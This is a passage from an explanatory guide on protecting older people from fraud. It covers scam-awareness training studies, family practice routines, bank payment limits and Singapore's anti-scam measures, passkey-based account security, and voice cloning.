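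Other lessons have faded faster. The Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group, a committee of officials, companies and academics, reviewed the research for the FTC in *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024). In one small study, researchers gave people a leaflet about fake technical support and staged that same scam two weeks later. They did no better than people who had never seen the leaflet. More than half gave the caller a number from the back of their identity card, even though they had also received a card holder with a further warning on it. In another study, the benefit of security training disappeared within a month. People who attended a tutorial on phishing emails were no better at spotting them six months later than they had been before it.

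Besides forgetting, overconfidence and strong emotion can make training less effective. The committee cites a survey of 2,000 adults in which 83% thought other people were more likely than they were to be scammed. People who believe this have little reason to pay attention to training. The committee also cites experiments suggesting that strong emotion, which fraudsters try to provoke, makes earlier warnings harder to recall.

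Reminders can also backfire. In one experiment, older adults who repeatedly heard a false claim came to remember it as true. The committee therefore suggests repeating what is true ("the government will never tell you to buy gift cards") and leaving out the scammer's version.

### Rehearsing what to do

Some of the most useful evidence comes from experiments on telephone fraud that AARP, the American organisation for older people, published in 2003. The experiments ended with a staged sales call. According to the Advisory Group, people who had worked out their own way of getting off the phone were less responsive to the fake pitch. Asking people to picture a man in a black ski mask at the door whenever the phone rang did not help, because it frightened them without giving them something to say to end the call.

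In another AARP experiment that Jensen and colleagues summarise, volunteers phoned people whose names the FBI had found on fraudsters' call lists. They warned some of the 119 people they reached about telephone fraud and chatted with the others about television. The people who got the warning were significantly less susceptible to a fraudulent pitch, but the pitch came within five days, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts longer.

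A larger experiment in 2014 tested warnings on 895 past scam victims, with a fake scam call two or four weeks later. Some people were warned about the same scam used in the call, and others about a different one. Both warnings helped. The warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals, but its effect seemed to fade with time, while the other warning's effect lasted. Families will probably do best by teaching the general pattern of scams, using a current one as the example.

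Preparing a sentence can also help people who feel it is impolite to hang up. In 1998 AARP was urging people to devise an exit line because its research showed that many older Americans disliked hanging up on anyone, as the Associated Press reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Polite Seniors Victimized By Telemarketers*. The idea has returned as the "scam script", a written refusal kept beside the phone, which ConsumerAffairs' *Why more seniors are keeping a scam script next to the phone* (2026) describes as increasingly popular. Its popularity doesn't show that it works, but people don't have to remember a note by the phone as they would a lesson.

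People can now practice responding to scams with AI. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a training exercise called ROLESafe and tested it on 144 older adults in China. One group chatted with a language model playing a scammer. A second group chatted with a model playing someone about to be scammed, and tried to stop that person from falling for it. A third group read completed scam conversations. All three groups also got written advice, which was all the control group received. Everyone then took a test on spotting signs of fraud in new examples.

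Both groups that took an active part scored higher than the control group. The helpers had the highest average score and did significantly better than the people who only read the conversations. The helpers may have done best because they had longer conversations and saw more of the warning signs. They chatted for about five and a half minutes per conversation and saw all three planted signs in 90% of their conversations. Those who faced the scammer lasted about three minutes and saw all three signs in only 35%, often because they lost interest and left. Leaving early is the right response to a scammer, but it shortened their training.

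About a month later, 84 people took a second test, and the groups no longer differed significantly. The training may not have worn off, though, because scores in the trained groups had barely changed, the control group's had risen slightly, and some groups had only 17 people left. Deng and colleagues also tested whether people recognized warning signs in text, not how they responded to a staged scam. Practice looks better than reading, but there is still little evidence that it prevents losses.

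### False alarms

Training can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling what is fake. In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) asked 214 younger and older adults to sort 24 emails into scams and genuine messages, then 24 more after a lesson. One group read about common features of scam emails, such as misspellings, a wrong address, urgency and requests to click a link. Another group read the same list and then practised finding the features in real scams. Both groups called more emails scams after the lesson, but neither became better at telling scams from genuine messages.

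In a made-up example, a woman receives 100 emails that ask her to do something, five of them scams. Before a lesson, she catches three of the scams and wrongly rejects 19 of the 95 genuine emails. After the lesson, she catches four scams but rejects 38 genuine emails, 19 more than before. By the usual statistical measure, her ability to tell the two apart has not changed. She has only lowered her threshold for calling an email a scam.

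In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) used an online experiment on phone scams in Kenya to test the kind of tips that organisations commonly give. Their policy brief, *Financial fraud in developing countries*, concludes that the tips did not help people distinguish scams from genuine messages and made them over-cautious. This is partly the fault of official senders, whose messages often contain the features that the tips warn about. If a bank texts its customers an urgent request with a link, those who have learned the tips will wrongly reject it. In the postal trial, a few recipients even worried that the inspectors' letter was fake.

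Alberts and colleagues think the extra caution may still protect people, but that depends on what people do with a message they distrust. Someone who deletes it could miss a hospital appointment or a real fraud alert, whereas looking up the hospital's number and ringing takes only a few minutes. Teaching people to check therefore reduces the harm from false alarms, while teaching them only to spot fakes makes them more suspicious without giving them a way to find out whether a message is real. Lists of warning signs also date quickly, because scammers can now use language models, which don't make spelling mistakes.

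### A practice routine for a family

No one has tested a complete family routine, so the advice below is inferred from the studies above. It focuses on actions because people's ability to recognise scams fades, and they sometimes mistake genuine messages for scams. AARP's slogan, *Pause. Reflect. Protect*, is modelled on the "Stop, drop and roll" that American children learn for fires. It may help people remember to stop, but families also need to practise what to do next.

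A first session takes about 20 minutes, in person or on a video call:

1. Everyone writes one sentence for ending a call and says it aloud. "I don't discuss money on calls I didn't make. Goodbye" will do, but people should choose their own words. The sentence then goes beside the phone.
2. One person plays a caller with an urgent story. The other uses the sentence, hangs up and really does make the call-back, finding the number without help.
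3. They swap parts, and the person the family worries about most plays the helper, talking a "victim" out of paying.
4. One of the calls is genuine, such as a pharmacy asking about a delivery. The right response is the same, to check by a known route, and the family sees that checking did no harm.
5. If the family has a code word, somebody asks for it and refuses to give hints. The family should also try an investment tip from an online friend, where the thing to practise is showing the offer to someone offline before paying anything.

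Nobody has established how often to repeat the training. The leaflet's effect was gone after two weeks, while Burke and colleagues' trial found benefits up to three months after the most recent lesson. A reasonable schedule is a short repeat after two weeks, a couple of minutes each month, and a full session with a new story every three months. The monthly version can be a single question during an ordinary phone call, such as "What do you say if the bank rings?" A conversation is better than a forwarded article, given how weaker readers fared in that trial.

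Employers test their staff with unannounced fake phishing emails, and the Advisory Group considers that kind of training promising. But families should announce their practice calls, because a surprise fake emergency call would frighten a grandmother, and she might take the next real emergency for a test.

Raising the subject of fraud can be harder than doing the exercise. *Blame and Shame in the Context of Financial Fraud* (2022), from AARP and the FINRA Foundation, argues that victims are often blamed for what criminals did to them. A relative who expects a lecture will keep quiet. In the postal trial's follow-up survey, most of those who answered the question had not talked to anyone about the fraud. But about 85% wanted the inspectors to alert them if it happened again, and far more people reacted to the letter with concern about further fraud than with embarrassment. People seem to accept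 warnings that don't blame them.

In their mailings, the inspectors asked recipients for help and avoided calling them victims, on the theory that the label can threaten a person's self-image and make the message backfire. A son can also ask for help by saying "I nearly fell for one of these last week. Can we practise together?", which is easier to hear than "Mum, you need to be more careful." Langton and DeLiema advise social workers to be firm about the danger of continuing with a scam, while also explaining how skilfully scammers persuade and reminding people that they can resist and help others. If a parent won't discuss money with a child, a friend of the parent's own age may do better. AARP's call centre director, Jean Mathisen, said that a call from a peer can sometimes make a significant difference.

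The family should also agree on what to say if someone pays a scammer despite the practice. "Thank you for telling me, let's ring the bank now" is enough. Everyone should say it aloud at least once, including those who are sure they will never be scammed.

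## Limiting what a deceived person can send

Practice makes people less likely to pay a scammer, but some will pay anyway. In Singapore, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). A limit on the account might have stopped some of those payments, because the bank applies it whatever the customer believes.

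### Deciding while calm

People who think the police are about to arrest them make choices they would reject a day later. Economists distinguish "hot" and "cool" states of mind. *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a research review for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, gives the cooling-off period on finance contracts as one response, since it lets customers who signed in a hot state withdraw once they are calm. A payment limit, by contrast, is something customers choose in advance, while calm, and it still applies when a phone call frightens them.

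Payment friction means any delay, limit, question or second approval between the decision to pay and the transfer. But the customer can usually remove it, and a scammer will explain how. If raising a transfer limit in the app takes thirty seconds, the limit delays the scammer no longer than that. So the first things to find out about any of these tools are how long it takes to undo and whether anyone else would notice.

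### Six tools and the ways round them

A daily transfer limit works best against frauds that rely on one frightening call, because the caller has to keep the victim frightened overnight to get a second payment. It does much less against an investment scam, because a victim with a £1,000 daily limit can still send £30,000 in a month. Customers also have to plan ahead for large bills, such as a builder's. A scammer can coach a victim to ask for a higher limit, so Singapore's major banks have added waiting periods when customers raise limits or change their contact details.

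A delay on payments to new payees only stops a fraudulent payment if somebody cancels it in time. The delay helps if the victim uses it to talk to someone, but it also holds up legitimate payments, such as paying a plumber on the day of the job. A patient scammer can get around it by having the victim add the payee early, send a small sum and wait until the delay no longer applies.

Singapore also delays large transfers. Since 15 October 2025, seven major banks have held for 24 hours, or rejected, digital transfers that would take more than half the money out of an account within a day. The rule covers accounts with at least S$50,000, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025*. Fintech News Singapore reports that customers get a notification and can cancel during the hold, and that the bank releases the payment if they don't.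 Standing instructions and recognised bills are exempt, according to the association's *FAQs on banks enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account draining* (2025).

People have complained about the hold in letters to The Straits Times, according to Fintech News Singapore. It applies even when customers move money to their own account at another bank, because banks can't verify ownership across institutions. OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* tells customers they can't opt out. A patient scammer could still empty a S$100,000 account in three days by keeping each instalment under half the balance, unless the bank's other fraud checks caught the pattern. Cash withdrawals at branches and ATMs also avoid the hold, according to RegTech Analyst's *Singapore banks tighten anti-scam transfer rules*.

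Locked savings are harder to reach. According to MoneySense's *Money Lock feature*, Singapore's version lets customers set aside part of their balance so that nobody can transfer it digitally, and they may have to visit a branch or ATM to release it. Customers can't use the locked money for ordinary purposes either. At OCBC, for example, they can't pay regular bills with it.

How locked money is released affects how easily a scammer can get it. OCBC customers can unlock money instantly at an ATM with a card and PIN, which a scammer can talk someone through by phone. UOB's *Money Lock FAQ* describes a similar ATM release, but also a separate LockAway Account that pays out only in person at a branch, where staff can ask questions. The branch account is the better choice for a household worried that a member could be persuaded to send money. In countries without either option, a savings account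 that requires a month's notice for withdrawals offers similar protection.

A second approver is someone who must agree before a payment goes out. Only this tool requires the consent of a person the scammer hasn't been manipulating. An ordinary joint account doesn't provide it, because either holder can usually pay alone, so the household has to ask for an account that needs both signatures. A second approver restricts autonomy more than the other tools do, since an adult needs permission to spend her own money. A scammer will give the victim a cover story for the approver, such as a deposit on a flat, or say that the family can't be trusted. Nobody appears to have tested second approvers in a trial.

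A trusted contact is someone who can be alerted about an account but has no control over the money in it. Singapore's state pension fund, the CPF, lets members name up to two people who receive copies of notices about important transactions but can't see the account or move money, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. American brokers ask customers for a similar contact, whom the firm can call if it suspects exploitation. A trusted contact works best when payments are also delayed, because a notice is little use once the money has gone. Scammers can get around this by having the victim pay from an account with no trusted contact, or tell the contact to expect "a surprise".

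The last tool is a name check, in which the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns her if they differ. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) notes that this helps when an impostor poses as somebody else but gives his own bank details. The check takes a few seconds, but it can set off a false alarm when a genuine payee banks under a different form of her name. It can't reveal that a seller has no laptop to sell. Scammers also tell victims to ignore the mismatch, or give them the real name of a "mule" (someone who lets criminals use an account) and call him an agent.

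The name a payer sees also has to be the recipient's registered name. In June 2026, Singapore's banks withdrew a feature that let retail customers receive payments under a nickname, because scammers could use it to pose as legitimate people or organisations.

The name check may work better when the bank's app shows it alongside the fraud warning. Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021) describes a half-finished experiment in which 1,478 people started a payment in a separate app and approved it in their bank's app. About 26% made a fraudulent payment when the first app showed the name check and the bank's app showed the fraud warning, compared with 20% when the bank's app showed both. Every version included a name check, so the experiment doesn't measure how much fraud the check prevents.

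### The banking-app experiment

Akesson and colleagues ran a more thorough test of friction inside the payment screen. They built a simulated banking app, modelled on a real one, and asked British adults to deal with three payments: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. For each participant, one of the three was fraudulent, with telltale signs such as awkward wording or an email address that didn't fit. The body responsible for the UK's open banking standards commissioned and funded the work.

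Participants earned half the value of any genuine payment they made and lost the full value of a fraudulent one. They also lost the value of any genuine payment they cancelled, so refusing everything was a bad strategy. The researchers paid them £1 in real money for every £1,000 they won.

Chance decided which of eight versions of the app each person used. The versions combined three changes to the app:

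- Targeted warnings, for which the app asked more about the payment and displayed warnings mainly when it looked risky.
- Persuasive messages, which told people how much they stood to lose or appealed to social norms.
- Prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or ringing the bank.

| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
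| Standard | 22% | 57% |
| Standard, persuasive messages | 18% | 51% |
| Standard, buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard, messages and buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Targeted warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Targeted warnings, persuasive messages | 22% | 67% |
| Targeted warnings, buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Targeted warnings, messages and buttons | 6% | 49% |

Akesson and colleagues report that targeted warnings with buttons cut fraudulent payments from 22% to 4%, an 81% reduction. Persuasive messages reduced them by 18%, but only in the standard app, and made no difference when added to targeted warnings.

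Most of the reduction in fraud seems to have come from the buttons, which more than halved fraudulent payments on their own, while targeted warnings without buttons had no measurable effect on fraud. Targeting let more genuine payments through, probably because people saw fewer pointless warnings. The researchers suggest that people may need a reminder that they can stop, and an easy way to do it, more than they need further information about fraud. The buttons also helped participants aged 55 and over more than younger ones.

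The effect of persuasive messages faded quickly and was no longer significant when the fraud was the third payment. Targeted warnings with buttons kept working, cutting fraudulent payments from 27% to 5% when the fraud came first and from 18% to 1% when it came third. But the test covered only three payments in one sitting, and someone who sees the same cancel button several hundred times a year may stop noticing it too.

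The type of fraud also affected how many people paid. In the standard app, 33% of people paid for the fake laptop, about twice as many as fell for the invoice or the tax bill. The best design brought that down to 5%.

### From the simulation to a live scam

The researchers recruited 15,888 people, but only 8,958 completed all three payments. The comparison between designs is probably still sound, because there is little sign that some versions drove away more people than others. The groups ended up almost equal in size, between 1,105 and 1,147 people, with similar ages, incomes and banking habits. The dropout does make it harder to apply the result more widely, since the 44% who left may also be the people who tap through a bank's screens without reading.

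Participants had little money at stake, since falling for the fake tax demand of £1,345.90 cost them about £1.35. They also read in the instructions that some payments might not be legitimate, and became so wary that those using the standard app refused 43% of the genuine ones. Most importantly, nobody was on the phone telling them what to press. A cancel button helps people who already have doubts, but a scammer who has spent six weeks on a victim has been working to remove those doubts.

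Fraud was also far more common in the experiment than in real life. Compared with the standard app, the best design stopped 18 of every 100 fraudulent payments and 7 of every 100 genuine ones. If a bank got those results when one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent, it would stop nearly 400 genuine payments for each fraudulent one. Akesson and colleagues expect fewer genuine payments to be stopped in practice, because their instructions had made participants suspicious. Still, the calculation shows why banks want to direct friction at the riskiest payments. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's review, people who see too many warnings also get tired of them and click through by habit.

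A live trial would settle much of this, but Akesson and colleagues think it might need many millions of payments. The figures banks publish are hard to interpret. According to Finextra, National Australia Bank said that over two months customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after seeing its alerts. Some of those payments must have been genuine, and some customers would have changed their minds without an alert.

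Gulesci (2024) and colleagues at the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin registered a newer trial, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, to test 3,000 people in another simulated app. Just before confirming a payment, participants would see general fraud tips, tips about the particular type of scam, a visual warning or nothing extra. The planned sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points, slightly less than the effect of the persuasive messages in the British experiment. The researchers planned to finish in 2025, but no results seem to have appeared. In October 2025, the Payment Systems Regulator's review still found relatively little research on whether such measures work outside experiments.

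### Singapore's many measures

Singapore seems to have tried more of these tools at once than any other country. By the end of June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked close to S$49 billion with Money Lock, or roughly S$83,000 each. Its stated purpose is to limit losses if a criminal gets into someone's digital banking, so protecting customers who are persuaded to send money is more of a by-product. In early 2024, Fintech News Singapore's *Over 61,000 Singaporeans Utilise Money Lock* reported no known fraud involving the feature, but it was only a few months old and its first users were probably cautious.

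Singapore's banks also offer a kill switch that lets customers freeze their own accounts if they suspect fraud. The CPF launched its version, the Safety Switch, in February 2026 for members aged 55 and over. It disables online services and stops withdrawals, and members can reverse it only in person or through a hotline. A kill switch can prevent further payments to a scammer, but customers won't use it until they suspect fraud.

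The strongest measure is for people who refuse to believe that they are victims. Since July 2025, the police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of someone who keeps trusting a scammer despite police efforts to convince them otherwise. The police had issued 12 of these orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, and two had expired after the legal maximum of five extensions. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved their requests. Banks said gentler restrictions, such as a spending limit, would need major changes to their systems, so the government decided not to make them a priority. The number of orders issued had reached 18 by the end of June.

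Scams fell while all this was going on.

| Singapore | Scam cases | Change on a year earlier | Losses | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37,308 | −27.6% | S$913.1 million | −17.9% |
| January to June 2026 | 16,821 | −14.4% | S$410.6 million | −17.9% |

The police say only that the 2025 figures "cautiously" suggest their strategy has made scammers' work harder. That caution is justified because, in the same period, Singapore tightened the rules for online platforms, blocked hundreds of millions of suspected scam calls, restricted the accounts of mules and introduced caning for scammers. Without a comparison group, the national totals can't show how much of the change came from each measure or from scammers' own decisions.

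Cases were already down 26% in the first half of 2025, before the police could issue restriction orders and before the 24-hour hold began, so neither measure can explain the early part of the fall. Eighteen orders are also far too few to change a national total noticeably. About a third of the drop in cases in 2025 came from e-commerce scams, in which sellers typically take payment and deliver nothing. The average loss in these scams was around S$2,500, and only transfers of more than S$25,000 can trigger the hold.

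Meanwhile, cases in which scammers posed as government officials more than doubled in 2025, and losses from them rose by 60% to S$242.9 million, before falling in early 2026. Victims also handed over gold bars in at least 131 cases in 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025*. The police believe that scammers are turning to gold to avoid stricter bank checks and better detection of mule accounts. The trend began before the October hold, since the Singapore Police Force had already described it in its figures for the first half of the year. By 2026, victims were also giving couriers cash, luxury watches, and bank cards with their PINs. A household that limits transfers therefore needs to limit cash as well, and to agree that nobody hands valuables to a stranger.

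### Setting up one household

A hypothetical 74-year-old widow has £60,000 in savings, a pension of £1,800 a month and a daughter in another town. The amounts below are illustrative because nobody appears to have tested which limits work best.

1. She moves £55,000 into an account that requires a branch visit or a month's notice, and keeps £5,000 within reach for a broken boiler or an urgent trip.
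2. She sets a daily limit of £500 for transfers and £200 for cash, a little above what she needs in a normal month. She also cancels her overdraft and lowers her credit card limit to £1,000, because scammers persuade people to borrow.
3. She asks the bank how customers raise these limits, and picks the slowest method it offers.
4. She saves her regular payees now, so that a delay on new ones will rarely trouble her, and turns on the delay if the bank has one.
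5. She turns on alerts for payments over £100. If the bank allows a trusted contact, she names her daughter. Otherwise she promises to ring her before paying anyone new more than £300.
6. She finds out how to freeze her card and accounts, and writes the bank's number beside the phone.
7. She makes a genuine payment of £600 to see what happens, and reviews the limits after three months. If they keep getting in her way, she should raise them a little before she loses patience and removes them altogether.

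A caller would now need eight days to take the £5,000 through transfers and cash withdrawals. Debit card purchases, such as gift cards, could empty the account faster, so keeping money out of the account matters more than the daily limit, which resets every night.

### When the danger is a relative

The same settings can give one member of a family power over another. A son who has to approve his mother's payments can block one to a solicitor, or to a friend he dislikes. A husband who gets copies of his wife's alerts may find out that she is saving to leave him. Some relatives also steal, and they can plausibly ask for someone's login by saying they want to protect them from scammers.

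The CPF's trusted contacts can't touch the money or open the account, which makes theft harder, but they still learn about important transactions. Official powers also carry risks. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that when Singapore passed a law in September 2026 letting police order banks to disable scam accounts, members of parliament worried that innocent people could lose access to theirs.

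Families can reduce the danger by starting with tools that give nobody else any control, such as transfer limits and notice accounts. If the account holder wants a second person involved, she should choose that person herself, after talking to the bank alone. A safer choice is someone who isn't her carer, doesn't live with her and doesn't expect to inherit from her. She must also be able to remove that person without their consent. An adult who understands the risk can refuse all of these restrictions, in which case the family can still use the call-back and the practice calls.

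## Securing accounts, phones and identity

A payment limit also slows a thief who gets into an account without the victim's help, but it is better to keep the thief out. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal needs a password, a phone number or enough personal details to impersonate the victim, who may not know it is happening. Most of the defences are settings that people change once, so they don't depend on anyone staying calm during a phone call.

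### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is addressed to organisations. The attackers use AI agents, which carry out much of a break-in without a human at the keyboard. Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC found these agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

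Japanese companies reported 830 breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about five times as many per day. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of the breaches to AI tools, but notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect several companies, so attacks may have risen less than reports. The 260 million figure counts many people more than once.

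The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a Trump administration order requires the term (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI describes attackers who quickly reuse any login details they find and try common passwords on many accounts.

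A household can't stop a shop or an airline from losing customer data, but it can make its own data less useful to criminals. A password stolen from a shop won't open any other account if its owner used it only there. Stolen personal details are a harder problem, because people can't change their date of birth. These details can also show criminals whom to target. In November, an incident at a Japanese broker exposed 1.68 million sets of customers' asset data, according to Nippon.com's *1.68 M. Customer Asset Data Sets Exposed at Rakuten Securities* (2026).

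### How a passkey works

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of matching digital keys, one secret and one public.

1. When the customer sets up a passkey, her phone creates both keys. It keeps the secret key and sends the public one to the bank, and it records the web address where the pair belongs.
2. When she logs in, the bank sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The phone or browser checks the address of the site and looks for a passkey that belongs there.
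4. She unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, her face or the phone's PIN, which the bank never receives.
5. The phone uses the secret key to sign the random number, and the bank checks the signature with the public key.

A fake site has a different address, so the phone finds no passkey for it at the third step. The customer doesn't have to notice the misspelling in the address, and she has nothing to type or read out. A criminal who breaks into the bank's records gets only public keys, which are useless for logging in.

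A passkey protects only the login, so malicious software on a computer can sometimes take over a session that is already open. A passkey also does little good if the site still accepts the old password, because scammers can use a fake page to claim that passkeys are "temporarily unavailable" and ask for the password instead.

### Passkeys compared with codes

Many sites ask for a password and a one-time code, which arrives by text message or comes from an app on the phone. Either kind of code stops a criminal who has only a stolen password, but criminals can steal both kinds through "real-time phishing". The victim types her password into a fake site, which then asks for the code. The criminal enters the password and code at the real site before the code expires.

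| Login method | Stops a thief with a leaked password | Stops a fake site that relays codes | Stops a thief who hijacks the phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password alone | No | No | No, if the site resets passwords by text |
| Password and text code | Yes | No | No, if he also has the password |
| Password and app code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Passkey, with no weaker way in | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The best-known measurements are from 2019, when Google reported that codes sent by text message stopped all automated attacks on its accounts, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of targeted attacks. No one who relied only on a security key, a small device that works on the same principle as a passkey, fell victim to targeted phishing. Criminals can now buy tools that relay codes automatically, so text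 codes probably stop less than 96% of bulk phishing today.

The most useful recent figures come from Japanese brokers. Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) asked them to require phishing-resistant logins, such as passkeys, by the end of June 2026. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *139 Unauthorised Trades in Brokerage Accounts in October* (2026) gives the FSA's provisional monthly counts.

| Month | Unauthorised logins | Unauthorised trades |
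|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 5,490 | 3,033 |
| May 2026 | 222 | 106 |
| June 2026 | 171 | 104 |
| July 2026 | 18 | 5 |
| August 2026 | 42 | 25 |
| September 2026 | 43 | 3 |
| October 2026 | 168 | 139 |

Unauthorised trades fell by 95% between June and July, just after the deadline. The drop is consistent with passkeys working, but there was no control group to compare it with. Unauthorised trades had already fallen from 3,033 in April 2025 to 116 that December, long before the deadline, so other things were reducing them too. The counts also combine all login methods, so they can't be used to calculate a takeover rate for either passkeys or codes.

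Then, in October, the number of trades rose above June's level. The FSA gave no reason, and many brokers were still introducing the new logins. But that month two brokers described a way around passkeys. Phones often back up passkeys to the owner's Apple or Google account so they also work on a new device. SMBC Nikko Securities' *Beware of Takeovers of Apple and Google Accounts That Store Passkeys* (2026) warns that someone who takes over that account may be able to use the passkeys in it. Mimura's *SBI Securities Suspects Break-ins Through Hijacked Google and Apple Accounts* (2026) reports that SBI suspected this had already happened to some of its customers. Criminals may also have found passwords that people had saved in online notes. Nobody has shown that these cases explain October's rise, but they are a good reason to secure the Apple or Google account first.

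Passkeys are also easier to use than most alternatives. Companies in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) reported that 93% of passkey logins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. The alliance is an industry group that promotes passkeys, and its figures measure how often genuine customers could log in, not how well passkeys keep thieves out.

### An hour's work, in order

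The order below is a judgement based on how much each step protects, since no trial has compared them.

1. **The main email account and the Apple or Google account (20 minutes).** Whoever controls the email account can reset most other passwords. Give each account a password used nowhere else, add a passkey and turn on two-step verification. Remove old recovery numbers and unfamiliar devices, then print the backup codes.
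2. **Automatic updates (5 minutes).** Turn them on for every phone, computer and browser, and for the router if it has the setting.
3. **Banks, pensions and investments (15 minutes).** Add a passkey where the firm offers one, and otherwise choose app codes over text codes. Turn on login alerts.
4. **A credit freeze (15 minutes).** In the US, this means one request to each of the three main credit bureaus.
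5. **A lock on the phone number (5 minutes).** Look in the phone company's app, or ring the company.

Someone who has just learned that a company leaked a copy of their passport or driving licence should freeze their credit first. Replacing passwords they have reused on other sites will take more than an hour, but a password manager makes this easier by creating and storing a different password for each site. It also won't fill in a password at the wrong web address, although the user can still copy it there by hand.

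Updates come second because they take little effort and AI is helping people find software flaws faster. Major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, according to the NCSC's chief executive, quoted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Published fixes also give attackers clues to the flaws that remain on devices without the update. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. It is better not to use a banking app on a phone too old to receive updates.

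A credit freeze stops most lenders from seeing a person's credit file, and few will open an account without checking it. In the US, a freeze is free, and a credit bureau has to lift it within an hour of an online or phone request. People need to lift it before they apply for a mortgage or a car loan. A freeze doesn't protect existing accounts or stop a lender that never checks the file. Parents can freeze a young child's file too. Other countries have different arrangements. In the UK, the fraud-prevention body Cifas sells a two-year marker that prompts its members to make extra checks.

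Firms can also make stolen identity documents less useful. Many let new customers verify their identity with a photo of a licence, which a criminal could also do with a leaked image. Hayashi (2026), in *Regulator Urges Early Switch to Chip-Only Identity Checks*, reports that in October the FSA urged Japanese firms to start reading the document's chip instead, without waiting for the rule that will end photo checks in April 2027.

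The phone lock comes last because Americans' reported losses from SIM swaps in 2025 were only about a twentieth of those from account takeover. The lock is an instruction to the phone company not to move the number to another SIM card or company until the owner removes the lock. The three largest US carriers offer it free. It matters more for people whose bank accepts only text codes and for anyone publicly known to own cryptocurrency. A sudden loss of service where the phone normally works may be a sign of a SIM swap. The owner should borrow another phone and call the phone company, then the bank.

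### Lockouts and weak ways back in

Stronger account security makes it easier for people to lock themselves out. Suppose a man drops his phone in a river. His passkeys are saved in his cloud account, but when he tries to sign in on a new phone, the company sends a code to the old one. His backup codes are in his email, which he can't open without one of those passkeys.

*Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) compares the two main kinds of passkey. A passkey that never leaves one device is harder to steal remotely, but is lost with the device. A synced passkey survives the loss, but its security depends mostly on the company that stores it. Synced passkeys are the better choice for most households, as long as the account that stores them is properly protected. A second device that is already signed in, or a security key kept at home, provides another way into that account if the phone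 is lost. Printed recovery codes are best kept with the passports, away from the phone. Households can only be sure these backups work by signing in on another device without using their usual phone.

Thieves can also use account recovery methods to break in. A passkey is little help if the site will reset the account by text message or by asking for a mother's maiden name. People can invent answers to such questions and keep them in their password manager. An old recovery email address is also risky, because its owner no longer checks it and may not notice a break-in. Apple and Google let people name a trusted person who can help them recover an account without being able to open it. That person should call the account owner back before passing on any code, since the request could be from an impostor.

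Criminals have sent phishing emails in the names of Japanese brokers telling customers to register a passkey, according to INTERNET Watch's *Beware of Phishing in the Names of Brokerage Firms* (2026). Starting from the firm's app or an address typed by hand is safer. Customers shouldn't put off adding a passkey, though, because *"No Passkey, Possibly No Compensation"* (Tsukagoshi, 2026) reports that those without one could find it harder to get compensation.

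### When a relative needs access

Many older people manage online because a daughter knows the password and reads the code off their phone. If the daughter turns on passkeys without planning for this shared access, she may lock out her mother, herself or both. The common fix is to add the daughter's fingerprint to the mother's phone, but then she can approve anything her mother can, and the bank can't tell which of them did it. Giving a relative that power carries the same dangers as it does with payment approvals.

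If a daughter helps manage her mother's accounts, it is safer for her to have her own login. Some banks offer helpers read-only access or a formal mandate, which leaves a record of who did what and lets the mother withdraw the access. For accounts that allow only one user, some password managers can share a single passkey without sharing anything else. The mother should keep her own access, with her phone's PIN written down somewhere safe at home if she tends to forget it. A second trusted person should know where the backup codes are, in case the daughter is ill or falls out with her mother.

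Families should also check whose name is on the phone contract. If a son pays for his father's phone, only the son may be able to lock the number or report a SIM swap, and the phone company may refuse to speak to the father.

### Taking recordings off the internet

Removing recordings of their voice from the internet, as people are often advised to do, prevents cloning only if a criminal can find no other sample. In 2023 Microsoft researchers described a system that could imitate someone from three seconds of speech. A voicemail greeting, a friend's wedding video or a short call from someone pretending to have the wrong number is long enough.

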